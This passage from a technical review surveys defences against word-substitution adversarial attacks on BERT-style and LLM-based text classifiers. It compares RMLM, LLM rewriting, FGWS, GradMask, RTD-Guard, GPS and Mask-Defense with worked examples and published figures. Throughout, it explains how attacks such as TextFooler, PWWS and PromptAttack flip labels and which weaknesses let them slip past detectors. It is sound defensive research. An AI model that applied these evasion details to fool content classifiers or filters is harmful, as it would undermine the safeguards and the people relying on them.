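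*RMLM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) corrupts the text once instead of making many masked copies. It picks about 25% of the tokens and replaces half of these with random synonyms and a fifth with masks. The rest are replaced with an unknown-word marker or a random token, or left unchanged. A BERT model trained to undo such corruption then predicts a token for every position. Although the corruption is random, the method still depends on localisation, because the BERT model has to identify which words look like swapped synonyms. It can also change words that the random step left alone.

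RMLM draws two rebuilt versions of the text from the BERT model's predictions. If the classifier gives them different labels, RMLM rejects the text as attacked, unless the classifier's confidence was low to begin with. Otherwise it uses the label predicted with more confidence. When BERT was the classifier under attack, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 1.8% to 54.7% on film reviews and from 39.0% to 81.0% on news. Under BERT-ATTACK, it rose from 0.7% to 32.5% on film reviews and from 38.8% to 48.1% on news.

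Rejecting texts accounts for a large part of this. When Wang and colleagues switched off rejection, accuracy on news under BERT-ATTACK was 27.2%, lower than the 38.8% with no defence. They also put the random corruption and the repair in front of an ordinary BERT classifier and tested it against attacks on film reviews.

| In front of the classifier | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
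| Nothing | 1.8% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Random corruption | 30.0% | 22.5% | 6.2% |
| Random corruption, then repair | 39.7% | 16.3% | 2.9% |

Randomly damaging the text without repairing it gave most of the protection against TextFooler. Adding the repair weakened the defence against the other two attacks. The damage presumably helps because it makes the classifier's scores erratic, so the attacker can no longer tell which words matter. Wang and colleagues also trained the classifier on the repairing model's output. With no rebuilding, this trained classifier scored 33.8% under BERT-ATTACK, slightly more than the full system. Under TextFooler it scored 33.6%, well below the full system's 54.7%.

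Wang and colleagues, unusually, tested their own defence against an attack designed for it. The attack inserts special tokens that the repairing model is likely to replace with misleading words. It cut accuracy on news from 76.3% to 46.4%.

### Ask a large language model to rewrite the text

A chat model can be given instructions that explain the problem, whereas a masked language model only fills blanks. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 such instructions. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with TextFooler, had GPT-3.5 rewrite each attacked text once, and ran the classifier on the result.

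On news items with 50 substitutes allowed per word, BERT's accuracy after rewriting was 81.3%, compared with 95.1% on clean texts. On film reviews it was 73.5%, compared with 94.5% on clean texts. The paper compares these results with accuracies of 19.4% and 2.8% for undefended BERT under attack, but it takes those figures from Li and colleagues, whose attack may have run with different settings.

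The 81.3% is much less impressive because the prompt included the correct label. Moraffah and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was a teacher grading a quiz, that an attacker had manipulated the sentence, which label the classifier had wrongly assigned, and which label was correct. They then asked for a sentence with the same meaning that would receive the correct label. A defender doesn't know the correct label, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict.

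When Moraffah and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 simply to paraphrase the attacked news items, accuracy was 52.7%. That prompt is the only one of theirs that relies solely on information a real defender would have. A third prompt, without the instruction to aim for the correct label, reached 78%, which they take as evidence that the method works when the true label is unknown. But they probably still told GPT-3.5 that the text had been attacked and which label was wrong, and a real defender would have to work out both.

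GPT-3.5 selects which words to change, so any localisation happens inside the model. The published examples suggest that it often doesn't locate the substituted words. In a news item about a police fraud squad, TextFooler had replaced "fraud squad chief" with "deception battalion massa". GPT-3.5 rearranged the sentence but kept that phrase, yet the classifier returned to the right label with 99% confidence. In another item, consumer prices had fallen because a rise in energy costs had reversed. After TextFooler's changes, GPT-3.5 wrote that prices had fallen because of "a significant increase in energy costs". The classifier correctly labelled the rewritten text as business, even though it gave the opposite cause for the fall in prices.

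Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024), in *Large Language Model Sentinel*, wrote a prompt that a defender could use in practice. In their defence, LLAMOS, they describe the classification task to a language model and tell it that some sentences may be under attack. They instruct the model to leave natural sentences unchanged and modify attacked ones so that they get the correct label, which the prompt doesn't reveal. They also tell it to change as few characters as possible, correct the spelling and avoid redundant symbols.

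Lin and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, both used as classifiers, with PromptAttack, in which a language model writes the altered text. PromptAttack makes nine kinds of change, including typos, synonyms, stray symbols and full paraphrases, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for TextFooler. On short film-review sentences, the attack reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 97.7% to 43.0%, and rewriting raised it to 82.5%. Averaged over six language tasks, accuracy fell from 76% to about 43% and rose to about 70% after rewriting. For film-review sentences in which the attacker had replaced at most two words with synonyms, accuracy after rewriting was 85.0%.

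Some failures are hard to blame on the defence. In one example, the attacker changed "it's a charming and often affecting journey" to say that it was not charming. LLAMOS kept the "not", and the classifier answered "negative". Any reader would agree with that answer, but it counts as an error because the original sentence was positive.

In other cases the rewriting model missed an obvious trick, such as a sad face at the end of a favourable sentence. A follow-up prompt that described this trick raised accuracy from 89.1% to 97.7%, but a defender can write such a prompt only after seeing the attack. Lin and colleagues also used a second language model to attack the rewritten sentences again. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 56.3%, recovered to 84.4% after another rewrite, and fell to 43.5% after the next attack.

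### What changed in 2025

The methods so far date from when the usual victim model was BERT and the strongest rewriter was GPT-3.5. Models are now far more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to what rewriting could achieve today. The 2025 papers covered here mostly make the approach broader and easier to inspect, and they don't show a clear jump in accuracy.

*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single rewriting instruction with a step-by-step analysis by DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model analyses the text's characters, words, sentence structure and meaning, classifies the text as adversarial or not, and produces a cleaned version with an explanation. The explanation lists the words that the model flags as suspicious, which makes localisation explicit again.

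Guan and colleagues tested ExplainableGuard with the same victim, GPT-3.5, and the same attack, PromptAttack, as in the LLAMOS tests. They report attack success rates but no accuracies. On short film-review sentences, ExplainableGuard cut the success rate from 56.0% to 40.9%, while LLAMOS had cut it to 23.8%. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, ExplainableGuard cut it from 34.3% to 13.2%, and LLAMOS to 8.9%. Guan and colleagues accept that LLAMOS is the stronger defence on some tests and present the explanations as their main contribution. Two annotators looked at 40 successful repairs, and for 72.5% of them at least one annotator would have trusted the system on similar texts, compared with 42.5% without the reasoning steps.

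One of their examples is a film review that calls the film sad and touching, criticises the ending, and concludes "I hate the movie". The model correctly identified "hate" as an attacker's substitution and changed it to "love". But people also write reviews that praise a film and reject it at the end, and the same reasoning would reverse their opinion. A model that can correct "hate" to "love" has already determined the review's sentiment, so it could assign the label itself. Neither Guan and colleagues nor Moraffah and colleagues compare rewriting with this simpler option.

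TextShelter rewrites texts by translation rather than by prompting a chat model. It first turns look-alike characters back into ordinary letters and corrects the spelling, then translates the text into Chinese and back into English. Only the translation step deals with swapped synonyms. It changes the whole text without looking for altered words, and tends to replace rare words and odd phrases with common ones. The tests covered a convolutional network, two recurrent networks and BERT, with PWWS as the word-level attack. *TextShelter* reports an average accuracy gain of 30%, and gives the largest gain as 60% in one place and 70.7% in another. It also mentions LLMAD, another defence from 2025, which finds and repairs altered words as DISP does, but uses a fine-tuned large language model for the repair. LLMAD reportedly improved on the undefended classifier by 66.8% on average, at a relatively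 high cost.

### Cost, training data and damage to clean texts

The designs differ a lot in what they require from the defender. The table shows BERT's clean accuracy without and with the defence.

| Defence | Work per text | Needs attacked texts for training? | Clean accuracy, film reviews | Clean accuracy, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextShield | 80–90 ms, compared with 20–30 ms for BERT alone | Yes, 2,000 per label | 92.3% → 88.3% | 94.6% → 94.0% |
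| Text Adversarial Purification | 10 fillings, 10 classifications | No, but retrains the classifier | 94.1% → 93.0% | 92.0% → 90.6% |
| RMLM | 1 repair, 2 classifications | No, but retrains the classifier | 92.6% → 92.3% | 94.4% → 94.1% |
| MaskPure, winner only | 11 fillings, 11 classifications | No | 92.7% → 92–94% (100 texts) | 95.9% → 95.7% |
| Rewriting by a chat model | At least 1 call to a large model | No | Not reported | Not reported |

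TextShield runs fast, but its detector must first be trained on successful attacks. Shen and colleagues trained it on three other attacks before testing it against TextFooler, so it can work against some methods missing from its training data. For the BERT-ATTACK test, however, they included BERT-ATTACK texts in the training data.

The two defences that retrain the classifier don't suit a defender who only rents one. MaskPure and the chat-model rewriters do, but the rewriters can be slow. Guan and colleagues consider ExplainableGuard too slow for real-time use on large volumes of text, and recommend it for offline analysis or a few critical cases. TextShelter takes up to two seconds for an ordinary text and up to five for a very long one.

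Random changes do the most harm on short texts. On single sentences from film reviews, RMLM lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 87.9%. When it rejected every text whose two rebuilt versions disagreed, including those where the classifier was unsure, clean accuracy fell to 81.6%. The harm from rewriting by chat models is mostly unknown, because Moraffah and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Guan and colleagues do not report how well the classifier labels clean texts after a chat model has rewritten them.

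Small losses on clean texts matter because most incoming texts are clean. On film reviews, TextShield raised accuracy by 58.5 points on texts attacked by TextFooler and lowered it by 4.0 points on clean ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence helps only when more than about 6% of incoming texts are attacks. The threshold for Text Adversarial Purification against TextFooler with 50 substitutes is about 2% on film reviews and 8% on news. For RMLM on film reviews, it is below 1%. A defender who expects a smaller share of attacks would make fewer mistakes with no defence. A spam filter's operator might still accept the extra errors if one successful attack does more harm than many mislabelled ordinary messages.

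## How does a defender find the altered words, and what misleads it?

A defence that replaces only some of the words scores every word in the incoming text and replaces those that score highest. Unlike the attacker, the defender has only the altered text and the classifier's label for it, which is wrong if the attack succeeded. Researchers have tried six main kinds of score: how rare a word is, how improbable a language model rates it, how far the classifier's confidence falls when the word is removed, how large its gradient is, how much attention it receives, and how much it looks like a replacement.

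Most tests of these scores measure how well a method tells attacked texts from clean ones, not how well it locates the altered words. A method may detect an attack after finding only a few of those words. Zhu and colleagues, who developed RTD-Guard, ran several detectors on the same news items. The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random attacked text higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter rules on grammar and fluency.

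| Signal (detector) | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable text (GPT-2 perplexity) | 88.6% | 86.9% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Rare words (FGWS) | 84.2% | 91.0% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| Confidence without each word (WDR) | 97.2% | 96.9% | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| Gradient size (GradMask) | 96.4% | 95.6% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Signs of replacement (RTD-Guard) | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 97.5% |

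### Rare and improbable words

Substitutes tend to be rarer than the words they replace. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, counted how often both kinds of word occurred in the classifier's training texts. In PWWS attacks on film reviews, the typical replaced word occurred about 1,000 times and the typical substitute about 80. An attack that picked words and synonyms at random produced a wider gap, about 2,000 times versus 30. The gap therefore seems to come mostly from the synonym lists, since most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself.

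The detector FGWS replaces every word below a frequency threshold with its most common synonym or near neighbour, if that is more common than the word itself. If the classifier's confidence in its original label then falls by more than a set amount, FGWS flags the text as attacked. In one example, PWWS had changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". FGWS restored both words. DISP, the two-network defence from 2019, changed the unaltered "a" to "the", replaced "impertinent" with "little" and left "odoriferous" in place. On film reviews attacked by PWWS, FGWS detected 76.4% of the successful attacks and DISP 66.2%, each with false alarms on just over 9% of clean reviews.

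FGWS has few clues to detect when the substitutes are common words. Mozes and colleagues tried limiting the attacker to substitutes as frequent as the originals, and the attacks became much weaker because few candidates remained. In *GradMask*, Moon, Joty and Chi (2022) trained classifiers that kept only the most frequent 10% of the vocabulary and masked every other word, but PWWS still cut accuracy from above 90% to between 8% and 31%. However, between 28% and 56% of the substitutes fell outside the permitted vocabulary, so the attack did not use common words alone. The classifier masked those substitutes, which let the attacker in effect delete a word by swapping in a rare synonym.

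Detection also depends on where the attack gets its synonyms. FGWS and PWWS both use the dictionary WordNet, so FGWS can often look up the word that PWWS removed. FGWS does much worse against BAE, which takes its substitutes from BERT.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. If q is the probability that the model gives to each word after reading the words before it, then

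perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log q(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is an average over the whole text, so one odd word has little effect on a long text. If a substitution makes one word 100 times less probable and changes nothing else, the perplexity of a 44-word news item rises by about 11%, and that of a 160-word film review by only 3%. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the AUC against TextFooler was accordingly lower on film reviews (75.1%) than on news (88.6%). Perplexity also does little better than guessing against BAE, which picks words that a language model rates as probable in their context.

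A defender can also train a program on examples of altered words. Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021), in *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, did this with texts from word-level and character-level attacks, and they scored the result word by word. A simple classifier read BERT's representation of each word and decided whether an attacker had changed it. It reached an F1 score of 74%, averaged over altered and unaltered words, where random flagging reached 53%. (F1 combines the share of flagged words that are right with the share of altered words found.)

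The program often flags unaltered words next to altered ones, probably because BERT's representation of a word also depends on its neighbours. In "Hateful and dorky are the two best adjectives", the attacker had replaced the two adjectives, and the program also flagged the "and" between them. It did badly on tweets full of user names and web addresses, where much of the original text looks odd.

### The wrong label turns deletion scores around

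Except for signs of replacement, the remaining scores depend on how the victim classifier reacts. With deletion scores, the defender has to measure the fall in support for the predicted label instead of the true one.

The attacked toy text, "a slow film but tremendous acting", has a score of −0.3 and the label "negative". We define the support for "negative" as the score with its sign reversed, so it starts at 0.3.

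| Word | Support for "negative" after deletion | Fall in support for "negative" | Fall in support for "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | −0.7 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| a, film, but | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| acting | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| tremendous | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The altered word, "tremendous", ranks last in importance for the predicted label and first for the true one. With two labels the ranking reverses exactly, because the probabilities add up to one, so any fall in one is an equal rise in the other. Zhu and colleagues call this mismatch label shift and argue that it severely damages detection by word importance.

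Label shift doesn't hide every altered word. "Tremendous" ranks last because the attacker replaced strong praise with weak praise, which still counts against "negative". If the attacker had also replaced "slow" with "sluggish" (−2.0), deleting "sluggish" would lower the support for "negative" by 2.0, so "sluggish" would rank first and "tremendous" would still rank last. A deletion score can thus find substitutes that support the wrong label, but it misses those that still support the right label, only more weakly than the original words did.

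*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) builds a detector on the visible kind. Its word-level differential reaction (WDR) compares the classifier's raw outputs z after an unknown-word marker has taken the word's place. With c for the predicted label,

WDR(wᵢ) = z_c(x without wᵢ) − max over other labels k of z_k(x without wᵢ)

A word's value is negative when removing the word changes the label. The method relies on altered words having negative values, because removing them should restore the original label. The second column of the table gives the values for the toy text. Only "slow", which was not altered, has a negative value, and "tremendous" has the highest.

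A WDR detector could still flag this text correctly. It uses the values for all the words together, and a text whose label changes when one word is removed is suspicious whichever word it is. This is probably why WDR reached AUCs of 96% to 97% on news despite label shift. But a defence that then replaced whichever word had the negative value would replace "slow".

Using only the largest change in confidence works much less well. Moon and colleagues masked each word in turn and kept the largest change, on 100 attacked texts and their originals from each collection. The AUC was 62% on film reviews and 74% on news. In clean news items, the square of the largest change averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many clean items contained a word that the prediction depended heavily on. The original toy review also contains such a word, since its label flips without "superb".

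### Gradient size keeps its order

GradMask, Moon and colleagues' detector, computes the loss for the predicted label and ranks words by the size of its gradient. It then masks the top-ranked words, usually one to three, and flags the text if the squared change in confidence exceeds a threshold.

GradMask uses the predicted label, just as a deletion score does, so label shift might seem to harm it equally. With two labels it can't. Let m be the gap between the classifier's raw outputs for "positive" and "negative", and let p₊ and p₋ be the two probabilities. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of a label's probability, and its gradients with respect to a word's vector eᵢ have the sizes

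‖∂L₊/∂eᵢ‖ = p₋ × ‖∂m/∂eᵢ‖

‖∂L₋/∂eᵢ‖ = p₊ × ‖∂m/∂eᵢ‖

Switching the label used in the loss multiplies every word's score by the same factor, p₊/p₋ or its inverse, so the ranking of the words can't change. If we treat the toy score as m, the attacked text has p₊ = 0.43 and p₋ = 0.57. The loss for "negative" gives "slow" 0.43, "tremendous" 0.17 and "acting" 0.13, while the loss for "positive" gives them 0.57, 0.23 and 0.17, so "tremendous" ranks second with either label.

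Other scores that drop the sign, such as the one Shen and colleagues use in TextShield, keep a word from falling from the top of the list to the bottom. Label shift is therefore a problem for signed scores.

With more than two labels, the factor varies from word to word, and the order can change. The order should change little when the classifier gives nearly all its probability to two labels, as it often does just after an attack has pushed a text over the boundary between them.

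The defender also has to compute gradients on the altered text, whereas the attacker ranked the words of the original. This matters a lot in the toy classifier, because the attacker has replaced the word with weight 2.5 with one of weight 0.4. It may matter less in real networks. Their gradients measure how fast the output would change if a word's vector moved, not how much the word contributes, so a position can keep a large gradient after an attacker has put a weak word there.

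Moon and colleagues measured the share of altered words that GradMask ranked in its top five. For a RoBERTa classifier, the share was 72% on film reviews and 49% on news. For DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, it was 48% and 32%. GradMask could still detect attacks very well when most of the altered words fell outside its top five. Its AUC for DistilBERT was 95.5% on news items altered by TextFooler.

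How well the masking step works also depends on the classifier under attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, tested GradMask on news items altered by TextFooler. Its F1 score was 97% with BERT and 80% with a convolutional network. They explain that the convolutional network's confidence is moderate to begin with, so masking a word makes less difference.

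Zhang and colleagues' own detector masks one word at a time, has RoBERTa suggest three replacements, and counts how often a replacement changes the label. To save work, a second version uses gradients to skip the 70% of words that seem least useful. They report an 86% overlap between the skipped words and an oracle choice made after seeing which replacements changed the label. But skipping words at random would already give an overlap of about 70%, because the oracle put at least 70% of all words in the "not useful" group. "Useful" here also means only that replacing the word changes the label, and as "slow" shows, the attacker may not have altered that word.

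### Gradients, attention and chance compared

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, put several rankings into the same detector. GPS works in four steps:

1. Rank the words of the incoming text by importance.
2. Mask each of the top 20 words separately.
3. For each masked version, measure how far the classifier's internal representation of the text has moved.
4. Give the movements and the importance scores, in text order, to a small recurrent network trained to tell attacked texts from clean ones.

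The representation e(x) is the average of the vectors in the classifier's last layer, and the movement, called sensitivity, is one minus the cosine similarity:

sᵢ = 1 − cos( e(x), e(x with wᵢ masked) )

One of the four rankings uses gradient size, again for the predicted label. The second, attention rollout, estimates how much of each word's information reaches the last layer of the classifier. It does this by tracking the attention weights, which set how each layer mixes information from different words. These weights don't show whether a word supports or opposes the label. The third, Grad-SAM, multiplies attention weights by their gradients. The fourth ranking is random.

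Tuck and Verma tested GPS on film reviews, news and Yelp reviews, with RoBERTa and DeBERTa as the classifiers under attack. They used two word-level attacks, TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, and one character-level attack, DeepWordBug, for a total of 18 settings. The ratio in the table compares the average sensitivity of attacked and clean texts across all 18 settings. The accuracy is averaged over the 12 settings with word-level attacks. Half the test texts were attacked, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

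| How GPS chose its 20 words | Sensitivity, attacked ÷ clean | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 1.93 | 86.3% |
| Grad-SAM | 1.84 | 82.3% |
| Attention rollout | 1.91 | 75.9% |
| Random | 1.88 | 74.6% |

Masking a word moves an attacked text about twice as far as a clean one, and the ratio is almost as large for random words as for carefully chosen ones. This suggests that attacked texts are unstable throughout, since most of 20 random words in a long review are words the attacker never touched. Tuck and Verma write instead that altered words are disproportionately sensitive. Choosing words at random also raised accuracy above chance by about two-thirds as much as choosing them by gradient.

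Part of the remaining advantage of gradients may come from their overall size rather than from finding the altered words. GPS passes the gradient sizes to its network, and by the formulas above, each one includes the probability of the label that was not predicted as a factor. For a clean review that the classifier labels with 99% confidence, this factor is 0.01. For an attacked review just over the boundary, with 60% confidence, it is 0.4. Other things being equal, all the gradients in the attacked review are then 40 times larger, and the network could use this difference even if the gradients did not rank the words usefully.

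Low confidence alone is a strong clue. Moon and colleagues tried a detector that used only RoBERTa's confidence in its label. Against PWWS, its AUC was 92.2% on film reviews and 94.4% on news, compared with 95.4% and 95.7% for GradMask. On single sentences from reviews, it beat GradMask, 87.9% to 85.5%.

Better evidence for gradients comes from counting the altered words each method finds. In the longer 2025 version of their paper, Tuck and Verma report what share of the altered words was among the 20 words each method ranked highest, using Yelp reviews and RoBERTa. When the attacker had changed one to six words, gradients found more than 80% of them under all three attacks. Attention rollout did much worse once the attacker had changed more than six, and found fewer than 40% in the most heavily altered reviews. A top 20 narrows the search considerably in a Yelp review, which typically has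 about 150 words, but it would cover nearly half of a 44-word news item.

Tuck and Verma found that locating the altered words better went with better detection only in some settings. They scored each ranking by how near the top it placed the altered words, then correlated these scores with detection accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that the experiments came in the same order on both measures.

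| Experiments included | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.655 |
| TextFooler | 0.517 |
| DeepWordBug (character-level) | −0.103, not significant |
| News | 0.903 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.723 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.255, not significant |

The paper's summary gives a correlation of 0.65 for word-level attacks in general, but only BERT-ATTACK reaches that figure. Each correlation rests on 24 experiments that reuse the same four rankings, so it largely reflects gradients doing well on both measures and random choice doing badly on both. The correlation nearly disappears on IMDB. When TextFooler attacked RoBERTa there, GPS classified 84.6% of the texts correctly even with randomly chosen words, so a good ranking had less room to improve the result.

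### A model trained to spot replacements

Zhu and colleagues rank words without using the victim's label. They use ELECTRA, a language model trained with two networks. A generator hides about 15% of the tokens in a text and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives, and a discriminator learns to classify each token as original or replaced. This resembles the defender's task because an attacker also replaces words with plausible alternatives, though for a different purpose.

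RTD-Guard runs the discriminator on the incoming text and masks the five tokens that look most like replacements. It then queries the victim classifier twice, to compare its confidence in its original label before and after masking. It flags the text if the squared difference exceeds 0.09, meaning the confidence changed by more than 0.3. Checking 2,444 news items took 35 seconds, compared with 168 for GradMask, 384 for WDR and 9 for the classifier alone.

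RTD-Guard had the best results in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack, which covered news, film reviews and Yelp reviews with four attacks on each. The exception was TF-adj on film reviews, where its AUC was 96.5%, compared with 98.0% for a method that measures how unusual the classifier's internal representation is. RTD-Guard usually beat WDR and GradMask by only one to four points, so it is an equally important advantage that it needs no gradients or examples of attacked texts. The attacked texts used in the tests came from a ready-made collection, so none of the attackers had tried to evade the discriminator.

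The BAE attack evades detection by perplexity but not by RTD-Guard, although both detectors use a language model. Perplexity averages over the whole text, while RTD-Guard's discriminator evaluates each token using the words on both sides. The discriminator was also trained on replacements generated by another language model, and BAE also uses a language model to generate its replacements.

In one published example, a news item about a child from Russia, the attacker had replaced "adopts" with "enact" and the name "Victoria" with "Clockwork". RTD-Guard masked "Clockwork" and part of "enact", but put its other two masks on stray punctuation from a garbled apostrophe. In the item about the police fraud squad, it masked all or part of three altered words in a row, but also the unaltered word "chief". The discriminator flags whatever looks odd, and Zhu and colleagues note that in clean texts this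 tends to be names and rare terms. It also works only in the language it was trained on.

Using a fixed number of masks also limits how many altered words a defender can hide. In a report on an Olympic cycling race, the attacker had changed 11 words and RTD-Guard masked five of them, leaving "Dutch", "won", "decorating", "routing", "bicycles" and "Olimpia" in place. The classifier still returned to "sports" with 98% confidence.

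### Are gradients a good guide or a bad one?

Zhu and colleagues argue that label shift makes gradients unreliable, and that gradients fail to distinguish altered words from words that carry the meaning of a clean text, a problem they call signal entanglement. Tuck and Verma, however, found that gradients gave the best of their four rankings, even though they also computed the gradients for the predicted label.

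The claim that label shift misleads detectors is mostly wrong. Film and Yelp reviews have two labels, so using the wrong one can't change the order of gradient sizes. News items have four, so some effect is possible, but gradients still ranked altered words better than attention or chance did. Zhu and colleagues' own detection results don't show severe damage either. GradMask's AUC was never below 93%, and WDR's stayed above 95% even though label shift does affect its signed scores.

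The charge that gradients confuse important words with altered ones has better support. In the clean toy review, "superb" has the largest gradient, and masking it flips the label just as an attack would. Zhu and colleagues found that GradMask's F1 score dropped notably as more words were masked, mainly because it raised more false alarms on clean texts, while RTD-Guard's score stayed level or improved. Masking the most meaningful words in a clean text often changes its label, but masking a few names or stray symbols seldom does.

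GradMask's tests suggest that false alarms are more common on short texts. Moon and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate with the threshold set to catch 95% of PWWS attacks on RoBERTa. Masking three words instead of one lowered the rate from 14.3% to 8.6% on film reviews and from 13.9% to 9.3% on news. On single review sentences, which average 20 words, it raised the rate from 38.5% to 40.9%. The AUC fell to 61% on a reasoning test in which the answer depends on one or two words of a sentence. The verdict may appear only once in a short sentence, so the classifier can't do without those words.

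GPS is less prone to this confusion because it masks words one at a time and doesn't flag a text merely because one of them matters. The two papers' results are therefore compatible. Gradients can rank altered words high in attacked texts and meaningful words high in clean ones.

Neither paper shows whether gradients or a replaced-token discriminator would find more of the altered words. Tuck and Verma did not rank words with such a discriminator, and Zhu and colleagues compared detection scores but did not report what share of the altered words each method found.

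For a defence that repairs texts, the number of unaltered words on its list of suspect words matters as much as the number of altered ones. Suppose an attacker has changed six words of a Yelp review, and ranking the words by gradient puts all six in the top 20. A defence that replaced all 20 would also replace 14 words that the attacker had left alone, many of which would express the reviewer's opinion.

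## How can a rebuilt text still fool the classifier?

A defence can rebuild a text and leave the attacker's effect on the classifier intact. The attacked toy sentence, "a slow film but tremendous acting", scores −0.3 and needs a score above zero to get back its correct label, "positive". The three rebuilt versions below all stay negative. ("Movie" and "with" have a weight of zero, and "decent" has +0.5.)

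| What the defence does | Rebuilt text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the altered word and replaces another | a slow movie but tremendous acting | −0.3 |
| Finds the altered word but chooses a weak replacement | a slow film but decent acting | −0.2 |
| Paraphrases the whole sentence | a sluggish film with tremendous acting | −1.3 |

A defence that misses "tremendous", for any of the reasons in the previous section, may instead replace "film" with "movie". The classifier's score stays the same because neither "film" nor "movie" affects it.

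"Decent" fits the gap well and is still praise, but "slow" and "acting" together contribute −0.7, so a replacement restores the label only if it weighs more than +0.7. "Great", at +2.0, would be enough. A language model ranks candidates by how probable they are in the gap, without access to the classifier's weights.

A paraphrasing model can't distinguish the attacker's wording from the original author's. It keeps "tremendous" because the word is correct English, and that alone would leave the score at −0.3. Here it also replaces "slow" with "sluggish", a reasonable synonym that counts twice as heavily against the film. Locating altered words more accurately would help a defence that replaces single words, but not a paraphraser, which rewrites the text without searching for them. Making the paraphraser stay closer to the text would only preserve more of the attacker's wording.

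A fourth problem arises when the attacker has changed several words, because those the defence leaves in place can distort the repair of the others. Suppose the attacker had also changed "acting" to "posturing". A defence that finds only "tremendous" hides it, and a language model fills the gap in "a slow film but ___ posturing". The most likely words go with "posturing", such as "empty" or "endless", and few of them are praise. Hiding every suspicious word at once would avoid this but leave the language model less context.

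### Mask-Defense, a worked case from 2023

Several of these problems can arise in Mask-Defense, an early defence. *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (McDermott, Yang and Mao, 2023) used one copy of BERT as the victim classifier and another as the language model that supplies new words. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, treats masking and refilling as the forerunner of later methods such as DiffuseDef, which cleans up the classifier's internal representation of a text instead of rebuilding the words.

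Mask-Defense works in four steps:

1. Mask each word of the text in turn and have BERT predict it from the rest. If q is BERT's probability for the word that was there, the word's loss is −log q, so improbable words have a high loss.
2. Start with the word that has the highest loss, and go through BERT's 50 most probable words for that position in order.
3. Insert the first candidate that is similar enough to the present word. The cosine similarity of their word vectors must be at least two standard deviations above the average for all pairs of words. If no candidate qualifies, or BERT predicts the present word, leave it alone.
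4. Move on to the word with the next-highest loss, and stop after three replacements.

A word that fits its sentence can still get a high loss. McDermott and colleagues consider the gap in "I saw a big ___" a good place for a replacement because many words fit there. But for the same reason, even an unaltered noun there gets a high loss, and replacing it uses up one of the three replacements.

The similarity check can also lead to weak replacements. It compares each candidate with the attacker's word, since the defender doesn't know the original. Mask-Defense then takes the most probable candidate that passes, which may be no stronger than "decent". BERT also makes all its predictions from the attacked text at the start, so repairing one word can't improve the prediction for the next.

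McDermott and colleagues collected 1,000 successful attacks for each combination of two attack methods and two datasets, then ran Mask-Defense on them. The losses in this table are the victim classifier's losses for the correct label before the repair.

| Attacked texts | Correct label restored | Average loss, restored texts | Average loss, failed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, TextFooler | 79.0% | 1.28 | 2.24 |
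| News, PWWS | 68.8% | 1.58 | 2.75 |
| Yelp reviews, TextFooler | 75.6% | 1.47 | 2.69 |
| Yelp reviews, PWWS | 65.7% | 2.56 | 3.58 |

For Yelp reviews altered by TextFooler, these averages mean that the correct label had a probability of about 23% in the restored texts and 7% in the failed ones. Mask-Defense therefore did best on texts that were only just over the boundary between two labels. McDermott and colleagues attribute this to the fact that TextFooler can keep changing words until the label flips, while Mask-Defense has no access to the label and stops after three replacements, whether or not they were enough. They suggest first estimating how heavily an attacker has altered a text.

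Distance from the boundary can't fully explain why some rebuilt texts still fool the classifier. The Yelp reviews that Mask-Defense restored after PWWS attacks had an average loss of 2.56, almost as high as the 2.69 average for those it failed to restore after TextFooler attacks. PWWS tends to need fewer changes to flip a label, so each repaired word may undo more of the attack.

PWWS attacks were nevertheless harder to reverse overall. McDermott and colleagues suggest this is because TextFooler has stricter rules on grammar and meaning. Another possible reason is that Mask-Defense checks similarity with the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses to find substitutes, so a word that TextFooler removed should usually pass the check. PWWS takes its synonyms from a dictionary, so the words it removed may not pass.

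The limit of three replacements lowered the success rate surprisingly little on long texts. The Yelp reviews averaged 179 words and the news items 53, but the success rates differed by only about three points. This is probably because both attacks stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves long and short texts fairly close to the classifier's decision boundary.

This analysis shows which texts Mask-Defense failed on, but not why. McDermott and colleagues don't report how many of the altered words Mask-Defense found, so the failed texts could contain altered words it missed, weak replacements or both. Because of the three-word limit, some altered words always remain when an attacker changes more than three.

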